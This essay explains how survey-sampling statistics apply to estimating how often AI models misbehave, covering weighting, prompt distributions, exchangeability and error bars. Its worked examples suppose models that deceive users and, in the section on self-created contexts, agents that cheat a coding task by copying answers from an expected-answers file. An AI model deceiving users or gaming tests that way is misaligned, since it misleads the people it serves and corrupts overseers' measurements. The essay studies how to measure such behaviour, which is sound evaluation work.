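# Estimating how AI models behave from samples when the population cannot be listed

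## How does a sample come to describe a population?

Survey sampling is the branch of statistics that estimates a quantity for a large group by measuring a small part of it. Governments use it to estimate unemployment, and pollsters use it to forecast elections. AI developers and outside evaluators now publish similar-looking figures. They give a model a set of prompts, count the responses that show some unwanted behaviour, and report a percentage.

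Suppose that a model deceives the user in 12 of 1,000 test prompts, and the evaluator reports a deception rate of 1.2%. That rate describes only those 1,000 prompts, but readers almost always want to know about conversations that the evaluator never tested. The calculation alone doesn't show that the rate applies to those conversations. In a well-run survey, the way the surveyor drew the sample justifies applying the result to the whole population.

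The *target population* is the full set of units that a claim is about, such as the adults of Norway or last month's conversations in a company's log. A *sampling frame* is a list, or an equivalent procedure, from which the surveyor can select any unit of the population. A unit's *inclusion probability* is the chance that it enters the sample. In a *probability sample*, every unit of the population has a known inclusion probability above zero. Volunteers and hand-picked prompts make a *non-probability sample*, because nobody knows what chance each unit had.

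The definition depends on the sampler selecting at random, rather than trusting that the population is already well mixed. *Boundaries of Statistical Inference* (2020) gives the example of a shopper who judges a container of apples by the top layer, and so depends on the grocer not having put the best ones there. A statistician uses random numbers to pick from the whole container, and so does not need to trust the grocer. The chances of selection need not be equal, and the sample need not look like the population in miniature. Pfeffermann (2023), in *Comments on "Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling"*, doubts that probability or nonprobability samples ever do, even when the surveyor balances them in advance on known characteristics.

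### Neyman's case against the well-chosen sample

Statisticians took some forty years to agree on how a sample can describe a population. In 1895 Anders Kiær, the first director of Statistics Norway, proposed studying a carefully chosen part of a population instead of all of it. His colleagues at the International Statistical Institute objected to any use of sampling. *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling* (Kalton, 2023) quotes one of them, who wanted "no calculations when observations can be made". By the mid-1920s the Institute had accepted samples and considered two ways of drawing them equally acceptable: random selection, and *purposive selection*, in which an expert picks groups of units that together resemble the whole. The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman argued against treating the two as equals in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934).

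He could draw on a recent failure by the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani, who had needed to preserve a sample of the 1921 census before officials destroyed the original sheets. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the averages of seven characteristics matched those of Italy as a whole. The averages of other characteristics often did not match, and even for the seven, the spread of values differed from that of the whole country.

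Neyman explained that matching a sample to the population on one characteristic makes it match on another only if the two are related in the right way. A sample with the correct average birth rate gives the correct average income if income rises or falls with the birth rate along a straight line. He plotted the two for the Italian districts and found that the line was far from straight. He then built four small artificial populations of nine districts each, bending the relation a little further each time. The errors of the Italian method tended to grow with the bend, while those of the estimate designed for random samples did not change. He admitted that he could as easily have built an example in which the Italian estimate was more accurate. But he objected that a user of purposive selection cannot tell which case applies, since checking the straight-line assumption takes an enquiry about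 as extensive as the one the sample was meant to replace. With random selection, the surveyor can state how often the method will err, "whatever the unknown properties of the population".

Neyman also objected to the size of the units. Sampling twenty-nine enormous districts was like staking £100 on a single bet instead of making a hundred bets of £1. Brewer (2014), in *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling*, notes that the Italians could have taken perhaps 1,200 or 1,300 communes (the next smaller administrative unit) for the same share of the country, and he regards this argument as beyond dispute. Brewer is less enthusiastic about the confidence intervals that Neyman introduced in the same paper. Arthur Bowley, who had pioneered random surveys in England, asked at the meeting whether they were a "confidence trick", because they do not give the chance that the true value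 lies between the stated limits. They guarantee instead that, over many samples, intervals built this way will miss the true value no more often than a rate fixed in advance. Bowley was right about what this guarantee leaves out, but it is still much more than Gini and Galvani could offer.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

Neyman mostly considered samples in which every unit of a group had the same chance of selection. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) gave the estimator for chances that differ from unit to unit. It weights each sampled unit by the inverse of its inclusion probability. Brewer's intuition for this is that a unit with a one in ten chance of selection stands for itself and nine others that the surveyor did not draw.

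For example, an evaluator might have a log of 1,000 conversations, made up of 900 ordinary chats and 100 coding sessions. The evaluator suspects that an unwanted behaviour is concentrated in the coding sessions, so they sample those at a higher rate, randomly drawing 45 chats and 50 coding sessions. One of the sampled chats and ten of the sampled coding sessions show the behaviour.

| | In the log | Drawn | Inclusion probability | Show the behaviour | Each counts as | Estimated total |
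|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 900 | 45 | 0.05 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Coding sessions | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 95 | | 11 | | 40 |

The weighted estimate is 40 conversations in 1,000, or 4%. The raw share is 11 of 95, or 11.6%. It is nearly three times as high because coding sessions make up over half of the sample but only a tenth of the log.

In symbols, let $y_i$ be 1 if conversation $i$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, let $\pi_i$ be its inclusion probability, and let $N$ be the number of conversations in the log. The estimate from a sample $S$ is

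$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

This estimator is *unbiased*, which means that its average over all the samples that the design could have produced equals the true rate. To see why, let the sum run over the whole log and attach to each conversation a switch $I_i$, which is 1 if the draw picks the conversation and 0 otherwise. Over repeated draws the switch averages $\pi_i$, since that is what an inclusion probability is. So

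$$E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

The probabilities cancel and leave the true total. The derivation doesn't restrict the $y_i$, so the result holds even if deceptive replies come in clusters, appear only on certain days, or follow a pattern that nobody has modelled. The only randomness in the calculation comes from the draw, which the evaluator controls.

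Suppose the log contains 27 such chats and 20 such coding sessions, 47 in all. Repeated draws would include an average of 1.35 of the chats and 10 of the coding sessions, and 1.35 × 20 + 10 × 2 = 47. No single draw could give an estimate of 47, because every possible estimate is an even number. An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many draws, but the estimate from one sample can be far from the true value. A second chat with the behaviour would have raised the estimate from 4% to 6%, and having none would have lowered it to 2%.

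The standard error, the typical size of this chance error, is about two percentage points by the usual formula for a sample drawn separately within groups, and nearly all of it comes from the chats. The method in Neyman's paper reduces it by making the number drawn from each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation within it. For these data, that would mean drawing roughly 73 chats and 22 coding sessions, though the figure for chats is based on a single hit. The design in the table suits someone who mainly wants to know about coding.

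### Where the guarantee stops

The cancellation works only if each $\pi_i$ is above zero and known to the evaluator. Suppose a privacy setting hides 100 of the chats from the evaluator. Their switches stay at 0 in every possible draw, so the estimates average to the total for the other 900 chats. If 15 of the hidden chats show the behaviour, the estimate falls short by 15 on average, however many of the other chats the evaluator reads. Unless the evaluator assumes something about the hidden chats, they could add anything from 0 to 100 to the count.

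When selection probabilities are unknown, the resulting error is harder to notice. Suppose reviewers open chats partly because users complain, so a chat with a deceptive reply has a 0.1 chance of being reviewed, but the analyst assumes 0.05 for every chat. Each deceptive chat in the sample then counts as 20 when it should count as 10. The estimated number of deceptive chats is 54 on average, when the true number is 27.

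Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested a version of this on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated every response, so the true averages are known. They drew samples in which responses that the user had rejected had about twice the usual chance of selection, then analysed them as if they were random samples. At a budget of 5% of the responses, the correlation between being in the sample and the rating was only 0.029 in magnitude. Yet the bias persisted as the sample grew, and 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. An analyst could not have detected the problem from the sampled ratings alone. Kawano and colleagues point out that in deployed systems, a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention often decides which conversations reach a human grader, and they recommend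 a probability sample as the foundation for evaluation.

### Design or model

The methods described so far use *design-based inference*, which treats the population as a set of fixed numbers and gets its validity from the random selection of the sample. *Model-based inference* gets its validity from assumptions about how the data arose. The analyst treats the observed units as random draws from a *superpopulation*, a hypothetical larger population, fits a model to them, and predicts the unobserved units. *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (De Waal and Scholtus, 2023) illustrates the two kinds of target with traffic. The number of serious accidents last year belongs to a finite population, and the number expected in a year belongs to a superpopulation. Richard Royall argued for the model-based approach in 1970. The evaluator chooses the inclusion probabilities, so they carry no information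 about how the population behaves, and with a small sample a good model predicts much better than weights do. Morris Hansen and two colleagues replied in 1983 with a case in which a departure from Royall's model, too small for most tests to detect, still distorted the conclusions substantially. Brewer would use both approaches, relying on a model when the sample is small and on the design to protect against a wrong model as the sample grows. Some estimators combine the two, so that the model affects only the precision of the estimate and the random selection still protects against bias. These estimators require a probability sample, because without one the inference depends entirely on the assumptions.

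In practice nearly every survey needs some assumptions, because a perfect draw does not guarantee a perfect survey. Statisticians distinguish four sources of error.

- **Coverage error** arises because the frame omits part of the target population. A telephone directory has no entry for a household without a telephone.
- **Sampling error** is the luck of the draw. Two people each take a ladle from the same pot of stew, and one of them gets no meat.
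- **Non-response** is the absence of a usable answer from a unit that the surveyor did select. A school sends a questionnaire to every parent, and the ones working two jobs never send it back.
- **Measurement error** is a gap between the recorded answer and the truth. People who report their own weight tend to leave off a few kilos.

A larger sample reduces sampling error but not the other three kinds of error. For example, in 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* mailed ten million questionnaires to people on lists of telephone subscribers, car owners and registered voters. The two million replies gave Alf Landon 57% of the vote for president, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 61%. Kalton attributes much of the error to the wealth of the people on the lists and of those among them who replied, so coverage error and non-response biased the result in the same direction. Official surveys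 suffer from milder forms of both. Statisticians now routinely use models to adjust for them, as Valliant (2024) describes in *The Evolution of the Use of Models in Survey Sampling*, but the quality of the adjustment depends on the model.

### People on a payroll and situations on no list

*Progress in survey science and practice* (Särndal, 2025) traces a century of survey work to the assumption that a population is a finite collection of identifiable units. The staff of an AI laboratory easily satisfy it. Someone with access to the payroll can number 2,000 names and draw 200 at random, which gives every employee an inclusion probability of 0.1. Whether those 200 reply, and reply candidly, is a separate problem. In a country with no register of households, a statistician can draw geographical areas at random and then draw households within them, which gives a valid estimate without a list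 of every household in the country.

For the situations a model may meet, the unit is a *context*, meaning everything the model receives before it responds: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any files, and the results of any tools it has used. Most of the contexts a model will receive after release have not been written when it is tested. Area sampling does not solve this problem, because it depends on streets that already exist. One could in principle list every possible string of text up to some length, but almost all of them would be gibberish that no user will ever send. A company can list the conversations already in its log, and the 4% in the worked example is a sound estimate for that log. If an evaluator wrote the 1,000 test prompts by hand, no conversation outside them had a known chance of selection, so the design gives no grounds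 for applying the 1.2% to any of those conversations.

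## What population could a rate of model behaviour describe?

An evaluator who tests a model samples twice, first by picking a context and then by drawing one of the many replies the model could give. Survey theory fits the drawing of replies almost perfectly. It applies much less well to the choice of contexts, although that choice can change the reported rate by a factor of nearly a hundred.

### Drawing replies

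A language model writes by making random draws. Simmons and Hare (2023), in *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, describe the loop. The model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of a word). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats until it meets a stopping rule. The probability of a complete reply $y$ to a context $x$ is therefore a product with one factor for each token:

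$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The *elicitation probability* $p(x)$ is the chance that one reply sampled from context $x$ shows the behaviour. It equals the sum of $P(y \mid x)$ over all replies $y$ that show it. If only a few short replies count, for example when the model must answer "yes" or "no" to whether it ran some tests, anyone who can see the token probabilities can calculate $p(x)$ exactly. When replies are longer, there are far too many to sum over, but an evaluator can sample as many as they like and count how many show the behaviour. If $p(x)$ is 1%, a thousand samples estimate it with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, and a hundred thousand reduce that to about 0.03. An evaluator can give a model the identical context each time without one sample affecting the next, whereas a person polled repeatedly would remember having answered.

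The result depends on the sampler's settings. Suppose that when the model reports on the tests, the false answer has a probability of 10% and the true one 90%. Under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most likely token, the model never gives the false answer. Sampling at a temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The false answer then has a probability of 1.2% at a temperature of 0.5 and 25% at a temperature of 2. An evaluator who uses different settings from the finished product is estimating a different $p(x)$.

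### Averaging over contexts

Nothing comparable exists for contexts, since no software attaches to each one the probability that a user will send it. An average needs weights, so the evaluator has to supply a *prompt distribution* $D$, a rule that says how likely each context is. The *behaviour rate* is the average elicitation probability over that distribution:

$$R(D) = \sum_{x} D(x)\,p(x).$$

This is the chance that a context drawn from $D$ and sampled once shows the behaviour. The model and its settings determine $p(x)$, but the rate has no value until someone chooses $D$. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, a white paper for a planned programme of trials with real users, Schwartz and Waters (2026) complain that a published figure such as an 11% hallucination rate rarely indicates "11% of what, for whom, or under which conditions". They trace the variation in deployed systems to randomness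 in the model's outputs and to "user entropy", the differences in how people phrase requests, adapt their work and interpret the replies. In the formula, $p(x)$ accounts for the randomness and $D$ for the differences in what people send.

For example, suppose a model deceives the user in 0.1% of replies to everyday questions, 1% of replies during long coding tasks, and 20% of replies when it must report the result of a task it has failed.

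| Prompt distribution | Everyday questions | Coding tasks | Failed tasks | Behaviour rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic of a general chatbot | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.21% |
| Equal weights | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 7.0% |
| Test set written to provoke deception | 0% | 10% | 90% | 18.1% |

The highest rate is almost 87 times the lowest, although the model is the same in all three calculations. Other weights would give any figure from 0.1% to 20%. All three calculations are correct, but a person who reads that a model "deceives users 18.1% of the time" will probably assume the figure describes the chatbot.

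The choice of $D$ can also change which of two models looks safer. A second model with elicitation probabilities of 0.3%, 1% and 5% would look less safe than the first on the chatbot's traffic (0.37%) but much safer under equal weights (2.1%).

A rate that weights contexts equally depends on how the evaluator divides them. If the evaluator splits the everyday questions into factual questions and requests for translation, each with a 0.1% probability of the behaviour, the equally weighted rate falls from 7.0% to 5.3%. The same problem arises when an evaluator combines benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, has 12,257 items, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, has 500. Pooling the items gives the knowledge questions 96% of the weight, while averaging the two scores gives them half.

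Psychologists have faced the same problem. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) discusses a study that observed teachers during reading and mathematics lessons and averaged the two. Teachers behave quite differently in the two subjects, so the average may have distorted what the observers saw, although it might suit a head teacher interested in someone's teaching overall. Shavelson and Webb recommend reporting such results both separately and combined. An AI developer could likewise publish the three elicitation probabilities and let readers apply their own weights. This only partly solves the problem, because the 20% for failed tasks is itself an average over many different failed tasks, using weights that someone also chose.

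### Five candidate populations

The smallest candidate is a fixed benchmark, a published set of test items that usually count equally. The evaluator can run every item, so this is a census of contexts and only the replies vary by chance. But the population can change while the benchmark keeps its name. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes results for 72 models on LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming problems. Newer models have attempted all 1,055 problems, but older models attempted earlier sets of 713 or 880. Two LiveCodeBench scores may therefore be averages over different sets of problems. A benchmark also leaves out nearly every context the model will meet.

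A product's traffic in a stated period, such as one chatbot's conversations in September, is also finite, and a company with a complete log can sample it at random. This population matters because real people received the replies. It leaves out every other product built on the same model and every conversation after September. The mix of conversations also changes over time. If failed tasks grew from 0.1% to 0.5% of the chatbot's traffic and the share of everyday questions fell by the same amount, the rate would rise from 0.21% to 0.29% with no change in the model.

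An evaluator who has no access to a log may build a prompt generator, often another language model instructed to write test scenarios. That model also draws its text token by token, so $D$ is well defined and the evaluator can sample from it without limit. This gives the estimate a sound statistical basis, but few people care about the generator's output for its own sake. The population leaves out whatever the generator never writes, and changing the generator's instructions can change the rate. Schwartz and Waters similarly argue that automated tests with fixed prompt distributions remove the variability of real people and can miss effects that build up over time, such as growing reliance on the system.

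The set of all possible inputs includes every context. It is easy to sample by generating random strings of tokens, but almost all of them would be gibberish, so the estimate would be useless. People who talk about all possible inputs usually want to make a claim about the worst case, such as that no prompt will get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and an estimated average can't establish that.

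More often, evaluators seem to have in mind a hypothetical domain of tasks, such as "requests for help with software" or "situations in which a model could gain by deceiving its user". Such a domain includes prompts that nobody has written but excludes gibberish. However, its description doesn't specify how much weight each context should get, and it defines only roughly which contexts belong. Psychologists were arguing in the 1960s about whether something so loosely defined can be a population.

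### Loevinger's index and Cronbach's universe

Test theorists often treated the questions on a psychological test as a random sample from a population of questions the examiner could have asked. In 1965 the American psychologist Jane Loevinger objected, in a passage that Shavelson and Webb quote, that the questions on real tests almost always come from "expert selection rather than random sampling". More fundamentally, she argued, calling something a population implies that one could in principle catalogue or index all its members, even if nobody could ever complete the catalogue. Sampling "must be tied to such a display and indexing system", she wrote, or it can't be random.

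Loevinger's complaint about expert selection applies to any safety test for which staff write the prompts they expect to be revealing. Her demand for an index admits the set of all strings of text, since one can order them by length and then alphabetically, but that population is useless for studying language models. It excludes a useful population, plausible requests for help with software, because nobody has a rule that picks those requests out of the strings.

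Two years before her objection, the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues had recast the reliability of a test as how well one can generalise from one observation to a universe of observations. The idea grew into a book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues, 1972). In a passage that Shavelson and Webb reproduce, the book starts from the person who will use the score, who hardly ever cares about the particular questions, tester or day and would have accepted others just as readily. All the observations they would have accepted make up the *universe of admissible observations*. They want to know the *universe score*, which is the average over that universe.

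An investigator describes the universe by listing its *facets*, the features of the measurement that could have been different. For a test of an AI model, these might be the topic, the language, the system prompt and the available tools. A user can then generalise to part of the universe. For example, a bank that will deploy the model only in English would hold the language fixed and average over the other facets.

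The investigator can also measure how much each facet contributes to the error. In an example from Shavelson and Webb, two interviewers separately saw each of 20 disaster survivors, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Real differences among the survivors had a variance of 1.84. Inconsistency over particular survivors had a variance of 1.82 between interviewers but only 0.27 between raters. Real differences made up 33% of the relevant variance in the scores with one interviewer and one rater, and 56% with two of each. On these figures, adding raters while keeping a single interviewer would never raise that share much above 50%. An evaluator who draws more replies to the same prompts faces a similar limit, because the extra replies don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of prompts.

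An evaluator can use Cronbach's universe to define the *estimand*, the exact quantity that an estimate is meant to approximate. But the universe does not supply the random draw that Loevinger found missing, and the 1963 paper's result is for an observation "randomly sampled from the universe". Shavelson and Webb suggest a way around this, based on the work of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Observations are *exchangeable* if reordering them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. If the questions on the test are exchangeable with those nobody asked, Shavelson and Webb consider it reasonable to treat the test questions as random, even though an expert chose them. They think this could make random facets very common.

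This seems too generous for test prompts. Suppose an evaluator writes 1,000 prompts meant to provoke deception. A second batch written by the same person under the same instructions might be exchangeable with the first, but next month's conversations are not, because most of the users who start them will be trying to do something else. Exchangeability is also a judgement about the contexts, so an evaluator who relies on it has moved to model-based inference.

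In *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, McDonald (2003) defends domains of possible questions as the best foundation for test theory, but he expects the investigator to justify the assumption that the domain exists and is large enough to treat as infinite. A domain of questions about the keys of Beethoven's symphonies, for example, has only nine. McDonald adds that writing questions isn't like drawing people at random from a defined population. He conjectures that writers commonly produce their best questions first, and that later ones belong less clearly to the domain and start to cluster. If prompt writers do the same, their first hundred prompts will be a poor guide to the next nine hundred.

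### Replies, conversations, runs and users

After choosing a population, the evaluator has to decide whether to count replies, conversations or users. Suppose a log contains 1,000 conversations of ten replies each, and 50 of the 10,000 replies deceive the user. The rate per reply is 0.5%. If those replies fall in 50 different conversations, 5% of conversations contain a deception, but if they all fall in the same five conversations, only 0.5% do. Someone who started 300 of the conversations counts 300 times when the evaluator samples conversations and once when they sample users, so a rate per conversation gives heavy users more weight. An evaluator who wants to know how many people a model has misled therefore needs to count users. An engineer comparing two versions of a model may prefer to count replies, which are easier to collect.

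An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The natural unit for an agent is usually the whole run, because a small rate per step can produce a large rate per run. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of misbehaviour, about 63% of 200-step runs would contain at least one instance. Steps are rarely independent, so the evaluator has to observe whole runs to learn the rate per run.

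Truong and Koyejo point out that an agent test also changes what the evaluator is testing. They represent every evaluation as a table with a row for each system and a column for each item. For agents, an item is an episode of many steps, and a row is a model together with its *scaffold*, the software around the model that handles tasks such as search, tool use and error recovery. The scaffold contributes substantially to performance, so they treat each of the 134 rows in their SWE-bench table as a combination of model and scaffold. A rate of misbehaviour from such a test also describes the combination, so it may not hold if a company puts the same model in a different scaffold.

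### Contexts that the model creates

An agent also writes much of its own context. If $x_t$ is the context at step $t$, $a_t$ the action that the model takes and $o_t$ the result that comes back, then the next context is

$$x_{t+1} = (x_t, a_t, o_t).$$

Only the first context, $x_1$, is independent of what the model does in the run. The distribution of every later context depends partly on the model, so two models that start from the same tasks will soon face contexts drawn from different populations.

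Suppose a coding task includes a file with the expected answers, and a model can cheat only after opening it. Model A opens the file in 50% of runs and copies the answers in 10% of those, so it cheats in 5% of all runs. Model B opens the file in 5% of runs and copies the answers in 40% of those, so it cheats in 2% of all runs. An evaluator might save the contexts from A's runs just after it opened the file, and ask both models to continue from there. If B treats those contexts like its own, it will cheat four times as often as A, even though A cheats two and a half times as often as B when both start from the beginning. The saved contexts are a population that A's actions produced and that B would rarely reach.

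To avoid this, the evaluator can treat the starting situation as the context, including the instructions, files and tools, and count the whole run as one draw. Then $p(x)$ is the chance that a run from $x$ shows the behaviour, and $D$ covers only starting situations, which the model cannot alter during the run. But the evaluator must then provide everything that responds to the model during the run, such as websites, colleagues and users. Conversations have the same difficulty, because what a person writes next depends on the last reply.

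Over months, the model can affect the starting situations too. People whose coding requests keep failing may stop sending them, and people who find a new model reliable may trust it with longer tasks. So a company that releases a better model can expect the mix of requests to differ from its old log.

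## What does an error bar mean when the prompts were not drawn at random?

An error bar shows how far chance alone is likely to have moved an estimate from the true value. Its length depends on which parts of the test the evaluator counts as chance. The model's replies are drawn at random, but in most tests somebody chose the prompts. An evaluator can hold those prompts fixed and ask how much the result would change if the model answered them again. They can also imagine that the prompts were drawn from a larger population, called a superpopulation, and ask how much the result would change with a new set. These two approaches estimate different quantities, and the same data can give one error bar three times as long as the other.

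### Three standard errors from the same replies

Suppose an evaluator writes 100 prompts and samples ten replies to each. Ninety of the prompts never elicit deception, and the other ten elicit it half the time, so the deception rate over these prompts is 5%.

Let $m$ be the number of prompts, $k$ the number of replies to each, and $p_i$ the elicitation probability of prompt $i$. The estimate $\hat{R}$ is the share of all $mk$ replies that deceive. A single reply to prompt $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. If the prompts stay fixed, only the replies vary, and averaging $mk$ independent replies gives

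$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R} \mid \text{prompts}) = \frac{W}{mk}, \qquad W = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(1-p_i).$$

$W$ is the mean variance within prompts. That variance is zero for each of the ninety harmless prompts and 0.25 for each of the other ten, so $W$ is 0.025. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points.

Now suppose that the prompts are independent draws from a superpopulation in which the elicitation probabilities have variance $B$. The average of the $p_i$ would then differ from one set of prompts to the next, with variance $B/m$. The law of total variance adds this to the variation in the replies:

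$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}) = \frac{B}{m} + \frac{W}{mk}.$$

If the superpopulation has the same mix as the 100 prompts, $B$ is 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05², or 0.0225. The variance is 0.000225 + 0.000025, and the standard error is 1.6 points.

| What the evaluator treats as random | Variance | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to these 100 prompts | $W/(mk)$ | 0.5 points | 4.0% to 6.0% |
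| 1,000 replies, wrongly taken as independent | $R(1-R)/(mk)$ | 0.7 points | 3.6% to 6.4% |
| Prompts and replies | $B/m + W/(mk)$ | 1.6 points | 1.9% to 8.1% |

The middle row comes from putting 5% and 1,000 into the textbook formula for a proportion, and it is correct for neither question. Because $R(1-R)$ equals $B + W$, the formula divides both components by 1,000. $B$ should be left out for the fixed prompts. For the superpopulation, it should be divided by 100, because the evaluator wrote only 100 prompts.

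Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the same mistake on real data in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They ran 16 models on 99 programming problems from the website LeetCode, five times per problem with each of two instructions. The pooled interval was typically about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for those 99. As in the example, the models behaved consistently on most problems. On average, about 80% of the problems were either solved in all five runs or failed in all five.

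An evaluator can calculate both standard errors without knowing any $p_i$. The variance across prompts in the share of deceptive replies, divided by $m$, estimates $B/m + W/(mk)$. To estimate $W$ separately, the evaluator needs at least two replies per prompt, because a single reply can't show how much the model's replies to the same prompt vary.

### Choosing between the estimands

Most of the recent literature starts from the idea of a superpopulation. Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, complained in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that AI developers usually put their highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be noise. He proposed treating the questions as draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" superpopulation, so that a score estimates the underlying skill. He introduces this as a supposition and does not claim that anyone drew the questions this way.

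The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since given the two estimands separate names. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call performance on a fixed benchmark *benchmark accuracy*, and performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark *generalised accuracy*. They evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST notes in its summary of the work, *New Report*, that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A company could then truthfully report that its model beat a rival on the published questions without giving a customer with similar questions good evidence of which model to buy.

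Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalised accuracy with a *generalised linear mixed model*, which gives every question its own difficulty and assumes a distribution for the difficulties. This method produced shorter intervals than averaging did, but it requires more assumptions. The assumed distribution is usually a bell curve, which may suit exam questions but would fit the deception example badly, because ninety of its prompts are harmless and ten are dangerous. An evaluator of misbehaviour should therefore check the fit before accepting the shorter interval.

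Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures*, defends the fixed set as a target in its own right. Someone who compares two models on a published benchmark, or audits a fixed bank of questions, would use the same questions in any repeat, so differences between questions aren't sampling noise. In Ye's extreme case, a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Every repeat gives exactly 50%, so the correct error bar for the fixed set has zero length. A method designed for a superpopulation would still report a standard error of five points for 100 such problems. That is also correct for its own target, because another 100 problems from the same source might well contain 45 or 55 that the model can solve.

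The fixed set and the superpopulation are the two ends of a single formula. If the evaluator draws $m$ prompts at random from a bank of $M$, the variance is

$$\left(1 - \frac{m}{M}\right)\frac{B}{m} + \frac{W}{mk}.$$

When the bank contains only the 100 prompts in the test, the first term is zero. As the bank grows without limit, the bracket approaches one and the formula approaches the superpopulation formula. With a bank of 200 and the same mix of prompts, the standard error is 1.2 points. Unlike in the superpopulation case, the evaluator can actually draw the test prompts at random from the bank.

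A similar distinction applies to a company's log. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) separates the error caused by labelling only part of a finite population from the error that arises because that population is itself a draw from something larger. If a reviewer reads all 1,000 conversations in a log and finds the behaviour in 40, the rate in the log is 4%, with no sampling error. As an estimate of the process that generated the log, the 4% still has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, assuming the conversations are independent and the process is stable.

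### Why more replies cannot replace more prompts

In the superpopulation formula, $k$ divides only $W$, so even a million replies to each prompt would lower the standard error in the example only from 1.6 to 1.5 points. Writing 1,000 prompts and sampling one reply to each would lower it to 0.7 without using more replies than the original test. The pooled formula also gave 0.7, which would be correct for this design.

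How much repetition helps depends on how much of the variance comes from differences between repeated answers to the same question, rather than from differences between questions. Miller works through a test in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and unlimited answers would reduce it by two thirds. Zhou and colleagues found much less to gain on their programming problems, where unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that benefited most. They caution that this result is for one benchmark at a fairly low temperature, and that repetition would help more on problems of middling difficulty.

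Two tests with the same average score can also differ in how much of the variation comes from repeated answers to the same question and how much from differences between questions. NIST reports that a group of models scored about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their scores varied more from one table question to another. Repeating questions would therefore reduce the uncertainty more on the logic test, and adding new questions would reduce it more on the table test.

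Prompts cost more than replies, so the best design is rarely one reply each. If a new prompt costs $c_p$ and a reply costs $c_g$, the number of replies per prompt that minimises the variance for a given budget is

$$k^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

With the example's values, ten replies per prompt is the best choice if writing and checking a prompt costs about 90 times as much as sampling and grading a reply. That ratio seems plausible when experts write the prompts, but much less plausible when a language model writes them.

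Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance within prompts. In his evenly graded test, turned into true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero removes $W$ because the model always gives the same answer to a given question. But it also raises $B$ from 1/12 to 1/4, because the model now gets each question either always right or always wrong. This moves the variance to where extra replies can't reduce it, and the evaluator is also testing a model with different settings.

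The opposite error is to treat one reply as typical of its prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises studies that compare instructions using a single output from each, because chance differences between outputs can look like effects of the instructions. An evaluator can estimate an average over a thousand prompts from one reply to each, but can learn little about any single prompt that way.

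### Families of similar prompts

The formula assumes that the evaluator drew each prompt separately. In practice, prompt writers often invent one scenario and then change the names, the setting or the language. Suppose the 100 prompts consist of 20 scenarios with five versions each, and the ten that elicit deception are all the versions of two scenarios. The evaluator has in effect drawn 20 prompts, so the between-prompt term in the formula becomes 0.0225/20 and the standard error rises from 1.6 to 3.4 points. The usual 95% interval would start below zero, a sign that two scenarios that elicit deception are too few for the normal approximation.

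Survey statisticians describe this loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. With groups of size $n$ and a correlation $\rho$ between members of the same group, it is

$$1 + (n-1)\rho.$$

If the model always behaves the same way on all five versions of a scenario, $\rho$ is 1 and the variance between prompts is five times as large. If its behavior is no more alike across those versions than across prompts from different scenarios, $\rho$ is 0 and the grouping does not increase this variance.

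Miller borrows *clustered standard errors* from the social sciences for this problem, and calculates them for Anthropic models on popular tests whose questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the score was about as precise as one from 1,000 unrelated questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

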